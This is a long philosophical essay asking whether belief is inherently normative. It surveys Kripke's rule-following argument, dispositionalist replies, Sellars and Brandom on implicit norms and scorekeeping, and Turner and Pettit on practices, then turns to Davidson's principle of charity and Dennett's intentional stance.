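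The same difficulty arises for arithmetic. Jones may be sober, rested and good at sums, and still answer 115 because she wrongly remembers that a friend got 115 on a calculator. We can't exclude this case by describing only how alert she is. The argument is strongest against theories that explain one content at a time. A theory that assigned contents to all of a person's beliefs together, choosing the assignment that best fitted their dispositions overall, would not obviously have to assume any of those contents in advance. It would still have to explain why Smith's answers are errors under the best assignment, if they are.

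In her review of *Oughts and Thoughts*, Hannah Ginsborg (2010) suggests that dispositionalists may not need to specify ideal conditions, because they can identify meaning plus with the disposition to *add*. Appealing to a disposition to mean addition would be circular, but addition itself is a mathematical function, which we can mention without saying anything about meaning. On this view, when Jones gives the wrong answer, another disposition has interfered. This answers the sceptic's request for a fact about Jones. But it doesn't explain why her disposition to add, and not her disposition to slip up when she is tired, sets the standard for her answers, which is the main question for someone who wants to know whether regularities could amount to norms.

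One proposal appeals to people's dispositions to correct themselves, and takes what they mean from the answers they end up with. If Jones answers 115 in a hurry, she will probably change it to 125 when she checks, and someone who calls a cow "horse" in the dark will take it back in the morning. The proposal handles such ordinary slips well, and it uses the person's own responses instead of a list of ideal conditions. But checking can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. A change of answer is a *correction* only if the new answer is better, and coming later does not make it better. Some people would also never find their mistakes, however long they checked. Smith, for example, might get 115 every time she went over her sum.

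Other people could correct a person's answers, but Kripke pointed out that some people can't be taught, while others are so suggestible that they would also give up right answers if told to. If we count only corrections from people who know the right answer, we have assumed what we wanted to explain.

Even if a dispositionalist found conditions in which people give only correct answers, Kripke's third objection would remain. Salt dissolves in water unless the water is already saturated, and nobody thinks the undissolved salt has made a mistake. If Jones's wrong answers are just cases in which something interferes with her disposition to add, we need to know why they are mistakes and the salt's failure to dissolve is not. Boghossian was less sure that this objection succeeds. He allowed that a description of how a person's mind works when it functions properly might capture a standard as well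 as a tendency, and said we should judge such proposals one by one.

### Ginsborg's middle position

Ginsborg (2011), in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism About Rules*, tries to add just enough to dispositions to make mistakes possible. She imagines a child who has learned to count by twos by listening to others. The child says "40, 42", and someone asks whether she should have said 43 instead. She can't cite a rule, and may not even understand the question "What is 40 plus 2?", but she may well insist that 42 comes next. According to Ginsborg, the child takes 42 to be appropriate given the numbers she has already said, and this doesn't depend on her thinking that 42 follows a rule. Ginsborg calls this "primitive normativity".

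A parrot can learn to say "green" when it sees something green. It may generalise from its training in the same way as a child does, and the same explanation may account for why each says "green". But the child takes "green" to be the right thing to say. Ginsborg proposes that Jones means plus if she is disposed to give the sum and, whenever she does so, to regard her answer as appropriate given her previous uses of the word. If she forgets to carry and says 115, we can call this a mistake because she has failed to give the answer she was disposed to regard as appropriate.

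The proposal explains how somebody could learn a rule. If children had to grasp "add 2" before they could count by twos with any sense of getting it right, counting could not help them grasp it. It is less clear that the proposal answers Kripke. Ginsborg explicitly assumes that dispositionalists can answer his first two objections, and concentrates on the third. Her account works for Jones, who forgets to carry once. But Smith never carries and regards 115 as appropriate, so on this account she apparently means a different function and has made no mistake.

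We may also ask why the child's opinion counts, since another child might say 43 after 40 and feel just as sure. Ginsborg replies that 42 simply is appropriate and 43 is not, and that the possibility of disagreement gives us no reason to doubt this. Most people would agree, but the sceptic wanted to know what makes one continuation right, and Ginsborg treats this as something we can't explain further. Miller (2019), in *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity*, argues that her solution fails partly because it needs a better answer to the objection about finite dispositions, and partly because she denies that people's understanding of a word guides their use of it.

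If Ginsborg is right, premise (3) is true but requires less than it seems to. Regularities are not enough, but we need to add only a sense of appropriateness, which small children have without explicit rules. Using her account to explain belief, however, risks the same circularity as Hart's internal point of view, since taking an answer to be appropriate looks very much like believing that it is appropriate.

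### Correctness without "ought"

Hattiangadi agrees with Kripke that no existing theory explains how dispositions could determine what we mean, but she rejects his third objection. She thinks it confuses two claims. The first is that if "green" means green, a person applies it correctly only to green things. The second is that people *ought* to apply it only to green things. The first is true of every meaningful word of that kind, but the second is a prescription, and Hattiangadi denies that it follows. Lying is permissible in many situations, so a person who lies by calling a blue car green uses the word incorrectly but may be acting permissibly.

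Hattiangadi explains "correctly" as a stand-in for more specific words such as "refers to" or "is true of". Saying that Jones applied "green" correctly means only that the word is true of the thing she applied it to. This divides her uses into correct and incorrect ones but does not imply that she should aim for the correct ones. If she wants to tell the truth, she has a reason to call only green things green, but that reason comes from what she wants. Boghossian has since accepted that statements about semantic correctness do not imply such obligations, though in 1989 he already used "normativity" mainly to name the fact that meaningful words have conditions of correct use.

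Ginsborg accepts that meaning "green" by a word gives nobody a reason to tell the truth, but she thinks that calling a use of the word "correct" does more than describe it. Adding vermouth to gin is correct if someone is making a martini and incorrect if they are making a gin fizz. When we call it correct, we say not only that they added vermouth, or that this matches the description of a martini, but also that they met a standard that applied to what they were doing. Ginsborg thinks the same is true of words, and that a standard can apply to people without giving them a reason to meet it. This seems a fair description of how we use "correct", but she concedes that it does not refute dispositionalists, who may say that their theory explains standards of this weaker kind. To refute them, she relies on the stronger claim that a word has a meaning partly *because* there are correct uses of it.

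Ginsborg also asks whether Hattiangadi can reject the third objection and keep the second. If meaning implies no "ought", why must dispositionalists show which of Smith's or Jones's dispositions produce errors? Hattiangadi can give a good answer, which is that a theory of what "horse" means is wrong if it implies that the word is true of cows, whether or not anybody ought to speak truly. The second objection is about getting the facts of meaning right, so it doesn't depend on the third.

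This matters for the argument about belief because the second and third objections support different conclusions. The second, if it succeeds, shows that dispositions don't determine when a word or a thought is true. Together with premise (1), that nothing is a belief unless it can be correct or incorrect, this would already imply that a system with only dispositions has no beliefs. The argument would not need premise (2), that correctness brings a norm with it, so an opponent of normativism could accept all of it. The third objection concerns norms, but it relies on the step from "correct" to "ought" that Hattiangadi rejects. An argument that uses "norm" to mean a mere condition of correctness in one premise and an obligation in the other is not valid.

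*A Kripkensteinian Dispositionalism* proposes giving up correctness instead. It argues that people can communicate without any standard of correctness for their words, as long as their dispositions agree, and that even an isolated speaker's dispositions can be more or less stable. This view can accept premise (3) and reject premise (1). But the cow on a dark night is a serious problem for it, since if everybody agrees in calling the cow a horse, the view implies that nobody is wrong.

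### From words to beliefs

Kripke's examples are about words, but the first two objections apply equally to beliefs. Boghossian points out that we can't be sceptical about meaning alone. If words get their meaning from thoughts, as Paul Grice held, a sceptic who wants to show that words mean nothing must also show that thoughts have no content. If thoughts get their content from language, as Sellars held, meaningless words would leave thoughts without content. It also doesn't matter whether we think in something like sentences, since the sceptic relies only on beliefs having content.

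The objection about finite dispositions also applies to beliefs, because a belief's content covers cases the believer will never meet. Jones's belief that adding two numbers in either order gives the same result is about all numbers, including those she could never read. As with words, the objection leaves open only what she believes about cases beyond her reach.

The objection about mistakes applies to beliefs with more force. Someone who mistakes a cow for a horse in the dark has a false belief, even if they say nothing. If the content of the belief were whatever tends to cause it, the belief would be about horses or cows that look like horses, and it would be true. The same goes for animals without language. If a rustling squirrel regularly puts Malcolm's dog into the same state as a cat does, a simple dispositional theory implies that the state is about cats or rustling squirrels, so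 the dog could never mistake a rustling squirrel for a cat. Anyone who explains belief by dispositions has to say which of the dog's responses are errors, and why.

Kripke's third objection does not carry over to thought in the form he gave it. He says that Jones should answer 125 *if* she intends to be faithful to what she meant by "plus". People can have such intentions about words, and can also decide to use a word differently in future. But nobody first intends the concept of a horse to apply to horses and then tries to be faithful to that intention. Colin McGinn noticed this and concluded that Kripke's demand makes no sense for thought. Boghossian replied that the demand concerns what a word or thought means when a person uses it, not faithfulness to the past. On that reading the demand applies to beliefs, but only in the sense that beliefs have correctness conditions, which Hattiangadi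 can accept.

Her own argument does not easily extend to belief either. She used lying to show that people have no general obligation to apply words correctly. A person can have an excellent reason to *say* that a blue car is green, but it is much less clear that this could be a reason to *believe* it. So there may be a norm of truth for belief even if there is none for the use of words, but Kripke's argument about "plus" does not establish one.

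## Practices, sanctions and belief as a commitment

English speakers say "a big red ball" and not "a red big ball", and few could say why. If there are norms for speaking and thinking, most of them must apply to people who have never heard anyone state them. Wilfrid Sellars, an American philosopher who wrote about this problem from the 1940s on, and Robert Brandom, who developed Sellars's ideas, tried to explain how this is possible.

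### Sellars's regress

In *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954), Sellars sets out a regress which implies that nobody could learn a first language by learning to obey the rules for its words. To obey a rule, rather than just do what it happens to require, a learner has to understand it. But a rule is a sentence, so the learner must already know the language it is in. If they learned that language by obeying rules too, they must have known another language before it, and so on.

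The same problem arises for a single word. In *Language, Rules and Behavior* (1949), Sellars considers a rule that people should say "I see red" when they have a certain kind of experience. They can obey it only if they can tell when they are seeing red, which is most of what the rule was supposed to teach them, so at best it would give a second word to someone who already had one.

We could avoid the regress by saying that people follow a rule whenever their behaviour fits it, whether or not they understand it, but Sellars thinks this condition is too weak. His example is a dog trained to sit up when he snaps his fingers. The dog's behaviour fits a generalisation, but the dog is not acting on a rule. Sellars needed a condition stronger than this one but not so strong that it led to the regress. In 1949 he said only that a rule must in some sense be "internal" to the action, and that the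 regress is harmless as long as people don't have to run through the words of a rule every time they follow it.

Sellars (1974) later gave a fuller answer in *Meaning as Functional Classification*, where he describes pattern-governed behaviour. Such behaviour shows a pattern because something has reinforced the responses that fit it and weakened the ones that don't, not because anybody who behaves that way intends to produce the pattern. He compares it to the dances of bees, which natural selection shaped. Parents shape a child's speech in a similar way, except that they know what they are aiming at. They think the child ought to say "This is red" about red things and not about green ones, so they praise, repeat and correct. The child comes to say "red" at the right times without intending to produce the pattern.

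Sellars distinguishes between what ought to be and what someone ought to do. A clock ought to strike on the hour. Nobody can tell it to, but its owner ought to wind it. Similarly, a child's "This is red" ought to come when something red is in view, and the parents ought to bring this about. The child conforms to the first "ought" because the parents obey the second. So a rule helps explain what the child says, even though only the parents have grasped it.

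This distinction is useful to normativists because most beliefs are not actions. As Sellars points out, people can decide to look in the next room, but they can't decide to believe there is a burglar in it. If every norm told people what to do, it would be hard to see how any norm could apply to belief. But we call it correct to feel sorrow for someone who is bereaved, although nobody can feel sorrow at will. A belief might be correct or incorrect in the same way.

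The same is true of inference. Sellars's Jones thinks "All men are mortal, so no non-mortals are men". Smith thinks that he is entitled to say the first part and therefore entitled to say the second, which he then says. Only Jones has inferred that no non-mortals are men, because Smith's reasoning was about what he may say. If everybody had to reason like Smith before drawing a conclusion, nobody could ever draw one, because Smith's reasoning itself contains an inference, which would need the same kind of reasoning before it.

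The clock also raises a difficulty. If it strikes late, it falls short of a standard, but only its owner has failed to do something they ought to do. Premise (2) requires a norm that binds the *subject*, but at first the norm for "red" binds the child no more than the norm for striking on time binds the clock. Sellars answers that children grow up to become trainers, who can criticise what they and others say. This seems right about people, but it means that the norm binds only those who can think about their own thoughts and words.

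The account must also explain who trained the first trainers. A child can learn from parents who know the rules, but the first speakers had no such parents. Natural selection could have given them the patterns of behavior, as it did with the bees. But nobody thought that bees ought to dance as they do, so selection would not have made it true that speakers ought to follow their patterns, unless selection can itself set a standard. Gauker (2025) objects more generally that Sellars explains meaning by the moves and transitions that speakers make, but doesn't clearly explain what these are. Sellars does say that speakers respond to what they see with sentences, pass from one sentence to another, and act on sentences such as "I will now raise my hand". But listing these moves doesn't explain what makes any of them correct when no trainer has the rule in mind.

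### Norms that nobody has stated

Brandom takes up this question in the first chapter of *Making It Explicit*. He calls the view that all norms are explicit rules "regulism", and rejects it because of the regress. He calls the view that norms are just regularities "regularism", and rejects it because any behaviour fits many patterns. He concludes that some norms must be implicit in what people do. People treat some acts as correct and others as incorrect before anyone can state the rule.

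Brandom imagines a community without language in which people may enter a certain hut only if they show a leaf from the right kind of tree. When someone goes in without a leaf, the others beat him with sticks. Unlike Hart's churchgoers, they can't tell him he has done something wrong, but the beating is a sanction and, in Brandom's view, a way of treating what he did as incorrect.

Other sanctions change what a person is allowed to do. Suppose a man who enters the hut without a leaf may no longer come to the weekly festival. He can still turn up, but he would be wrong to. Unlike a beating, which we can describe by saying how people move their arms, this kind of sanction can't be described without normative words such as "may". If he comes anyway, the others might beat him with sticks or take away another of his permissions.

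People can also make mistakes when they punish each other. If a short-sighted villager beats a woman who was carrying the right leaf, he has taken her correct action to be incorrect. According to Wu (2022), in *Robert Brandom on Semantics and the Objectivity of Conceptual Norms*, Brandom grounds objective norms in this difference between being correct and being taken as correct. The difference also matters for language because, as Hattiangadi explains, Brandom starts by assuming that meaningful words have conditions of correct use. Words would have no such conditions if my use of a word became correct whenever my neighbours did not object.

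For Brandom, a norm depends on what people would be *right* to punish, not on what they happen to punish. Sanctions are therefore subject to norms as well.

### Keeping score on a swatch

In Brandom's account, someone who asserts something undertakes a *commitment*. They become responsible for defending the claim if challenged, and they allow others to repeat it on their authority. They may not be *entitled* to the commitment, just as someone can make a promise they are not in a position to keep. For Brandom, to believe something is to have a commitment that one could express by asserting it. Other people keep track of who is committed and entitled to what, which he calls scorekeeping. In *Action, Norms, and Practical Reasoning*, he says that the significance of a speech act is the change it makes to this score.

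Suppose Ann and Ben work in a fabric shop. Ann looks at a swatch, a small sample of cloth, and says, "The swatch is red." Ben now has several things to record.

Ben counts Ann as committed to what follows from her claim that the swatch is red, for example that it is coloured. What follows also depends on other facts. If Ben knows that the swatch comes from roll 12 and that each roll is a single colour, he can count Ann as committed to roll 12 being red, even if she has never heard of roll 12. He is not saying that she has had this thought. If somebody later shows her that roll 12 is blue, she will have to take back her claim or question something else, such as where the swatch came from.

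Ben also records what the claim excludes. If the swatch is red all over, it is not green all over. Brandom defines two claims as incompatible if being committed to one rules out being entitled to the other. Someone can still be committed to both, since people do contradict themselves, just as they sometimes make conflicting promises. If Ann then says that the swatch is exactly the green of her curtains, Ben will count her as committed to both claims but entitled to neither until she gives one up.

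At first Ben counts Ann as entitled to her claim without asking for reasons, because she has good eyesight and people are generally reliable about the colours of things in front of them. He would change his mind if he noticed that the only lamp in the room was red, or learned that Ann was colour-blind. Ann would then lose her entitlement, as far as Ben was concerned, but she would still be committed to the claim until she withdrew it. If he had already relied on Ann's word when telling a customer that the swatch was red, he would lose his own entitlement too.

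None of this settles whether the swatch *is* red. To call Ann's claim true, Ben has to commit himself to it. If he took the swatch outside this morning and saw that it was white, he will count Ann as committed to its being red and himself to its being white. So in keeping score he distinguishes what Ann takes to be so from what is so, although he relies on his own beliefs to judge what is so.

If beliefs are commitments, premise (2) is true by definition, because commitments are normative. But beliefs and commitments may not be the same. Ann is committed to roll 12 being red, but it would be odd to say she believes it. Someone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic is likewise committed to theorems that nobody has proved. Brandom thinks "belief" can mean either the commitments people acknowledge or everything that follows from them, and he prefers not to use the word in his theory.

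### People who don't believe what they say

In *Some Reflections on the Sport of Language*, Lance (1998) thinks that Brandom loses something important by doing without the word "belief". One tradition treats beliefs as causal posits, states we suppose people have in order to explain and predict what they do. Another, which runs from Wittgenstein through Sellars to Brandom, treats them as normative posits, which complete our picture of what people are committed and entitled to. Lance belongs to the second tradition but thinks that beliefs have to be both causal and normative posits.

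He imagines two people who say that junk food is bad for you. One believes it, and the other is playing devil's advocate. They have the same claim to defend and the same arguments for it, but only the believer tends to eat less junk food. A scorekeeper who is interested only in commitments and entitlements seems to have no reason to care about this difference.

Lance then describes a more extreme character, "Clinton", who often says things he is not prepared to act on, to see how people will take them. Clinton argues for his claims in the normal way, and if someone refutes one of them, he makes sure his behaviour fits the refutation, because he can't bear criticism. He seems to meet all the public standards for assertion, but he doesn't believe what he says.

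According to Lance, the difference matters because people rely on each other's word. We don't ask for evidence when people tell us their names or what time it is, and children couldn't learn what words mean if they didn't trust their parents. But we extend this trust only to claims that people believe. If a chess master says white has the better position, we may take her word for it even if she can't explain why. If we find out she would bet on black, though, we will want to see some analysis. So a claim's authority depends partly on whether it comes from a state that also guides what the speaker does.

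This is why Lance compares language to a sport rather than a game. A rook can be made of wood, metal or plastic, as long as the players move it according to the rules for rooks. A football also has a role in the rules, but it must be the right size and weight. Lance thinks a belief is like a football, because it must have the right causes and effects in addition to its place in the practice. He admits the argument won't persuade people who think we could in principle state all our reasons, since they can regard trust as a convenient shortcut.

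Lance makes a good case that people who give and ask for reasons need to distinguish belief from mere commitment. But he assumes that a belief gets its content from public language. Malcolm's dog has a state that guides its behavior, and nobody will ask it to defend the claim that the cat is in the oak. For Lance, the dog has the causal half of belief without the normative half. Someone who thinks the dog really is mistaken about the cat can use Lance's examples to argue the opposite, that belief comes first and language adds commitment to it.

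### Are sanctions only dispositions?

Worker honeybees sometimes lay eggs, and other workers usually eat them. There seem to be just two regularities here, one in laying and one in eating, although we can describe them as a rule against laying eggs and a sanction for breaking it. Perhaps the same is true of the villagers with their sticks, who are disposed to enter the hut with leaves and to hit people who enter without leaves. It isn't clear how adding the second disposition to the first could produce a norm.

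Brandom agrees that it couldn't, so he insists that the villagers can also go wrong in beating people. But if he says a beating is wrong because the other villagers would be right to punish it, we can ask what makes that punishment right. He accepts that this never leads to a level at which there are only dispositions, and says there are norms "all the way down". He wants to explain the norms for meaning and belief by the norms for how people treat each other, and doesn't claim to explain norms in general by something non-normative.

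*Brandom on the sources of normativity* describes social norm as the primitive concept on which Brandom wants to build his theory of meaning, and counts the chapter that introduces it among the most unsatisfactory in the book. The criticism seems justified if the chapter is meant to explain how creatures that can't state any rules could come to have norms, because the villagers in the story have norms from the beginning.

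Starting from sanctions may lead to the same circle that threatened Hart's account. The villagers have to beat the man *because* he has no leaf, which seems to require that they believe he has none. If the missing leaf merely triggers the beating, they are again like the bees. Brandom needs them to treat the man's act as incorrect without yet having beliefs, and it is hard to say what that would involve.

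Brandom might refuse to look for a fact that distinguishes the villagers from the bees. Brandom (2018) says that when we use normative words, we are doing something quite different from describing how the world is. On this view, when we say that the villagers have a norm, we are partly treating them as people whose acts we can assess. But then we need a reason not to treat the bees in the same way. If we answer that the bees are merely regular, we are assuming premise (3), that regularities alone never amount to a norm. So Brandom's account of norms gives us no new argument for that premise, though it does show what someone who accepts it can say about belief.

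### Can everyone be wrong?

Everyone could be wrong about the swatch under the red lamp, just as everyone could be wrong about the cow on a dark night. If the whole town buys its cloth in Ann's shop and says the white swatch is red, nobody is left to correct the mistake.

Brandom agrees that the whole town can be wrong, and he criticises other philosophers for talking as if a community could assess claims as a single person does. In his account there are only individual scorekeepers, each of whom distinguishes between what people take to be so and what is so. Ben can apply this distinction to Ann's views, to the whole town's and to his own views of yesterday. Nobody's score is final, and a majority has no special authority.

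In *Articulating Reasons* (2000) he supports this by comparing "The swatch is red" with "I am entitled to say that the swatch is red". The two have different consequences, even though people normally assert the first only when they could also assert the second. The first trivially implies that the swatch is red, but the second does not, because I could be entitled to say so and still be wrong if the lamp made the swatch look red. Similarly, everyone could agree that the swatch is red and be wrong. So someone who has mastered the sentence "The swatch is red" already distinguishes the swatch's colour from anyone's opinion of it, even a unanimous one.

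This shows that people who play Brandom's game have to allow that they could all be wrong. It is less clear whether it also explains what would *make* them wrong. Brandom can give the obvious answer, that the swatch is white, but only as one more scorekeeper, by committing himself to that claim. He thinks nobody could give it from any other point of view. This seems acceptable for swatches, since nobody can say what colour a swatch is without making a claim about it. It is less satisfying for norms. If the whole village beats people for carrying oak leaves, and no villager ever objects, it is hard to see what could make it true that carrying them was correct all along.

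### Turner's habits

Stephen Turner, an American social theorist, doubts that there are practices at all, if a practice is something that the members of a group share. In the 1930s the French anthropologist Marcel Mauss described how young women in Paris had begun to walk like the nurses he had seen in a New York hospital, which he attributed to American films. In *The Social Theory of Practices* (1994), Turner asks what could have passed from one person to another in cases like this. The women saw other people walk and formed habits of their own. Those habits produced similar steps but may have differed in other respects, just as two people can tie the same knot although one learned it from a rhyme and the other by watching. We have no reason to think that the women all acquired the same thing, a practice of walking in an American way.

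Turner thinks this is true of practices in general. People copy each other, get corrected and end up with habits that are similar enough for them to get along. In *Explaining the Normative* (2010), he adds that norms do not help explain what people do. An anthropologist can explain why islanders avoid a certain rock by saying that they believe it is taboo, without supposing that it really is.

Turner's first argument does little to weaken Brandom's view, because Brandom doesn't think that people in a practice have the same thing inside them. On his view, Ann and Ben may have very different habits, as long as each keeps score on the other. Joseph Rouse, an American philosopher of science, made a similar reply to Turner in *Social Practices and Normativity* (2007), arguing that people's acts form a practice because they answer to one another, not because they are alike. Two tennis players are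 playing the same game when one serves and the other returns, while two people who walk alike need not be doing anything together.

The second argument is more serious, because it implies that talk of one act "answering to" another describes only what people think about their acts. This is convincing for taboos, but it doesn't show that belief involves no norms, because Turner explains the islanders' behaviour by their *beliefs*, which may already involve norms. He would have to explain the beliefs themselves by habits and feedback, and would then face the same question as dispositionalists about what makes some of those habits mistaken.

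### Pettit's genealogy

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit first tried to answer that question in *The Reality of Rule-Following* (1990). In later work he has often used genealogies, stories about how creatures who lack some human capacity could come to have it by natural steps. Told as a genealogy, his account of rules begins with creatures who have only habits of response.

Suppose someone shows the creatures a few red things. These examples fit any number of rules, but the creatures are inclined to group tomatoes with them and leave out lemons. In this way the examples come to stand, for the creatures, for one rule rather than the others. But as with simple dispositional theories, the inclination alone would leave no room for mistakes.

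Pettit then adds a second habit. When two of the creatures respond differently to the same thing, or one of them responds differently from the day before, they assume that something has interfered with one of the responses and look for it. If Ann and Ben were such creatures and disagreed about the swatch, they would take it to the window, see that it was white and blame the lamp. According to Pettit, the rule requires the response that people are inclined to give in the absence of anything they would treat as an obstacle when sorting out such disagreements. He calls the account "ethocentric", from a Greek word for habit or custom.

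Because the creatures discover obstacles as they go, Pettit doesn't need the list of ideal conditions that Boghossian thought nobody could give. His account also allows for mistakes that everyone makes at the same time. If a whole village calls a cow "horse" on a dark night, in the morning the villagers will disagree with their earlier selves and attribute the mistake to the dark.

But it doesn't allow for a mistake that would never lead to disagreement. Other people will disagree with Smith, who never carries, and she may find out what she is doing wrong. In a town where everybody added as she does, they would all get 115 for 68 plus 57 and have no reason to look for an obstacle. Pettit, like Warren, seems to have to say that they mean something else by "plus" and are right. This is not absurd, since we would probably say the same if we visited the town and nobody could see anything wrong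 with the answer, even after counting out the marbles. But counting would normally give them 125, so such a town would be much stranger than it sounds.

A defender of premise (3) will object to the second habit. If Ann and Ben look for an obstacle *because* they think one of them has made a mistake, they already have the idea of a standard, and Pettit has not explained it. He can reply that at first they need only a tendency to stop and check when they disagree, and that they come to think of one response as a mistake only after checking has become a habit. This description has a clear advantage over that of Brandom's villagers, since it doesn't require norms from the start. It gives Pettit a difference between correct and incorrect responses, but leaves open whether the creatures also *ought* to give the correct ones, apart from their interest in agreeing with each other.

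Pettit and Brandom also disagree about people who are alone. For Brandom, commitments exist only where people can attribute them to one another. Pettit thinks a person could in principle follow a rule by resolving disagreements with her own earlier responses. If Ann were the last person alive, she could still call the swatch red in the evening, carry it to the window the next morning and find that she was wrong.

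## Whether attributing a belief is something one can do wrongly

Suppose someone watching Malcolm's dog says the dog knows the cat is in the maple, and is barking at the oak because it thinks this will get the cat out. That interpretation fits what the dog is doing, but it is a bad one. An attributor can also go wrong in simpler ways. "The dog thinks the cat is in the oak" is false if the dog is after a squirrel. Someone sitting with their back to the window who says it as a guess has no evidence for it, even if it is true. Anyone who says the oak thinks the cat is in the maple has attributed a belief to the wrong kind of thing.

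Attributions of belief can be false, be guesses or misapply words, but so can claims about rocks, so these faults don't suggest a norm that applies only to attributing beliefs. Geologists ought to have evidence for what they say about a rock, and a lucky guess violates this norm even though it is true. But the norm applies to anyone who makes a claim about anything. "The granite is lonely" is odder than an ordinary falsehood, and some philosophers would call it neither true nor false. Even so, we can explain what is wrong with it by saying what "lonely" means and what granite is like.

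The story about the maple is presumably false, but it fits everything the dog did, so it is harder to explain what makes it false. Davidson held that interpreters must find their subjects reasonable as far as they can, and that there is no fact about what somebody believes apart from this requirement. (He would not have applied this to the dog, since he thought dogs have no beliefs.) If he was right, one way of being wrong about beliefs depends on a standard of reasonableness that geologists don't need to apply to what they study.

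### Why did Ann take the umbrella?

Ben sees Ann take an umbrella as she leaves the fabric shop. He can explain this by many combinations of beliefs and desires, including these:

| Ann believes | Ann wants | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| It is raining, and umbrellas keep rain off | To stay dry | Nothing |
| It is raining, and umbrellas let rain through | To get wet | She has used umbrellas for years |
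| It is sunny | Some shade | She has just looked out at the rain |
| It is raining, and umbrellas keep rain off | To get wet | The umbrella would defeat her purpose |
| The umbrella is her sister's | To give it back | Nothing |

Everything in the last column depends on Ann being fairly rational. Her years of using umbrellas count against the second explanation only if she learns from experience, and the rain counts against the third only if she believes what she sees. The fourth is a bad explanation only if people tend to do what they think will get them what they want.

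Without these assumptions, Ben could watch Ann for as long as he liked and still not know what she believed. Suppose the wind turns the umbrella inside out and she pulls up her hood. Ben can keep the second explanation by adding that she thinks hoods let rain through as well. If she says she hates getting wet, he can decide that by "wet" she means dry. He can always save the explanation by adding another odd belief, much as one can always find a formula that continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with any number.

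We can't use rationality to choose between the first explanation and the last, though, since both make good sense of what Ann does. She may even have both sets of beliefs and desires but take the umbrella because of only one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* gives a similar example. A man wants to swat a fly, relieve a cramp and wave to somebody, but he moves his hand for only one of these purposes. Davidson argued that the man's actual reason is the one that *caused* the movement. So even for Davidson, the assumption of rationality only narrows down the possible reasons, and which of them the person acted on depends on which one caused the action.

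### Davidson on psychology and physics

Davidson thought that psychology differs from physics because it assumes that people are largely rational. In *Mental Events* (1970), he wrote that we should look for a theory that finds a person "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism*). New evidence can always lead us to revise our description of a person, and the better revision is the one that makes more sense of them as a whole. Physicists also revise their descriptions, but they don't prefer a description because it makes its subject more rational.

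Davidson concluded that no strict law, meaning one without exceptions, could connect beliefs with states of the brain. Suppose neuroscientists propose that everyone whose brain is in a certain state believes it is raining. They then find Ann in this state while she is hanging out her washing and remarking on the lovely weather. If the proposal were a strict law, they would have to say that she believed it was raining, whatever else she said and did. Davidson thought we would give up the law instead. He still held that every belief-forming event is a physical event, but that strict laws apply to it only under its physical description.

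The argument makes it plausible that there are no such laws, but doesn't prove it. Two methods with different standards can agree in every case. Surveyors can measure a distance with a tape or by timing a pulse of light, and a law connects the results. Davidson needs the further claim that what makes best sense of people will sometimes diverge from what their brains are doing, which is only assumed in the example of Ann.

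There is also a difficulty in calling the assumption of rationality a norm, because a principle can be indispensable for describing something without being a norm for the thing described. Davidson himself compared the assumption with the principle that if one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, then the first is longer than the third. Anyone whose measurements regularly violated this principle would not be measuring length, but the principle places no obligation on the rods.

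### How much irrationality Davidson allows

People contradict themselves, believe what they would like to be true and act against their better judgement. Davidson accepted this and wrote several papers about it. He required only that such failures be exceptions. If Ann believes that umbrellas keep rain off and that this one doesn't, we can take her to be confused about this umbrella. If she seemed to have no sensible beliefs about umbrellas, rain or getting wet, we would have no reason to say that her confusion was about umbrellas.

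This protects the view from an obvious objection, but it also makes a norm harder to find there. It must be possible to violate a norm. On Davidson's view, having beliefs requires being largely rational, so nobody can have beliefs and violate that condition. Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss have argued for this reason that his principle of charity does not prescribe anything. Ann can violate a narrower requirement, such as not contradicting herself, and still be largely rational. But the possibility of exceptions does not turn a condition into a norm. A forest has to be mostly covered in trees, but there is nothing wrong with its clearings.

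The rule against spearing in ice hockey applies even to the players who break it. If Ann contradicts herself, by contrast, Davidson can say that she is an exception to a pattern that believers mostly fit, but he needs another argument to show that she ought not to have contradicted herself.

In *Mind Re-ascribed*, Bruno Mölder (2018) doubts that interpreters have to assume even this much rationality. He argues that they need only some connection, rational or not, between a person's mental states, behaviour, surroundings and past. People with the Capgras delusion, for example, believe that an impostor has replaced somebody close to them, but many never look for the missing person. We can learn to expect this and still say what they believe. Davidson could answer that we know a man's delusion is about his wife only because he has so many ordinary beliefs about her. That seems right for delusions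 limited to one topic, which include most of the examples in this debate. Mölder's point still holds against anyone who makes consistency a test for each belief separately.

### Schroeder's objection

Schroeder (2003), in *Donald Davidson's Theory of Mind is Non-Normative*, distinguishes a norm's "categorisation scheme", which sorts things into kinds, from its "force-maker", which gives the norm its authority. A club's dress code, for example, sorts clothes into formal and informal, and members ought to wear formal clothes because they agreed to the code when they joined. The sorting alone doesn't oblige anybody to wear anything, and a tailor who has never heard of the club could use it to arrange his shop. Davidson's theory uses rationality to sort creatures into those that have beliefs and those that don't, and to work out which beliefs they have. According to Schroeder, the theory contains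 no force-maker, so it doesn't imply that anybody ought to be rational.

One reply is that the theory does contain norms, but they apply to interpreters. Schroeder anticipated this reply, noting that astronomers can also interpret a radio signal well or badly when working out whether a quasar caused it, and nobody concludes that quasars are normative. Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, thinks this comparison misses what is distinctive about Davidson. A quasar would exist even if nobody interpreted its signals, whereas Davidson thought that beliefs exist only where people interpret one another, and that interpreting people means trying to make them as intelligible as possible. On this reading, what Ann believes depends on how Ben and everyone else *ought* to interpret her, so the theory does contain a norm.

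Curry may well be right about Davidson, but this norm applies to interpreters, and premise (2) requires one that applies to the *subject*. Similarly, a vase's value may depend on what a competent valuer ought to say about it without any norm applying to the vase.

Laanpere (2016), in *Normativity-based Autonomy of Folk Psychology Reconsidered*, accepts that rationality makes part of our talk about minds normative, but argues that this part is small. In his view, most of the distinctions we draw between mental states are descriptive. We can tell whether somebody is nervous or bored, for example, without asking which they rationally ought to be.

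### Dennett and the thermostat

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett agreed with Davidson that we find out what people believe by assuming that they are rational, but thought the purpose was to predict their behavior. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. We can apply the laws of physics, or we can assume it will work as it was built to, as we do with an alarm clock. The third way, which Dennett called the intentional stance, is to treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its needs, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. Someone playing against a chess computer can't calculate what the electricity in its chips will do, but can safely predict that it will take an undefended queen.

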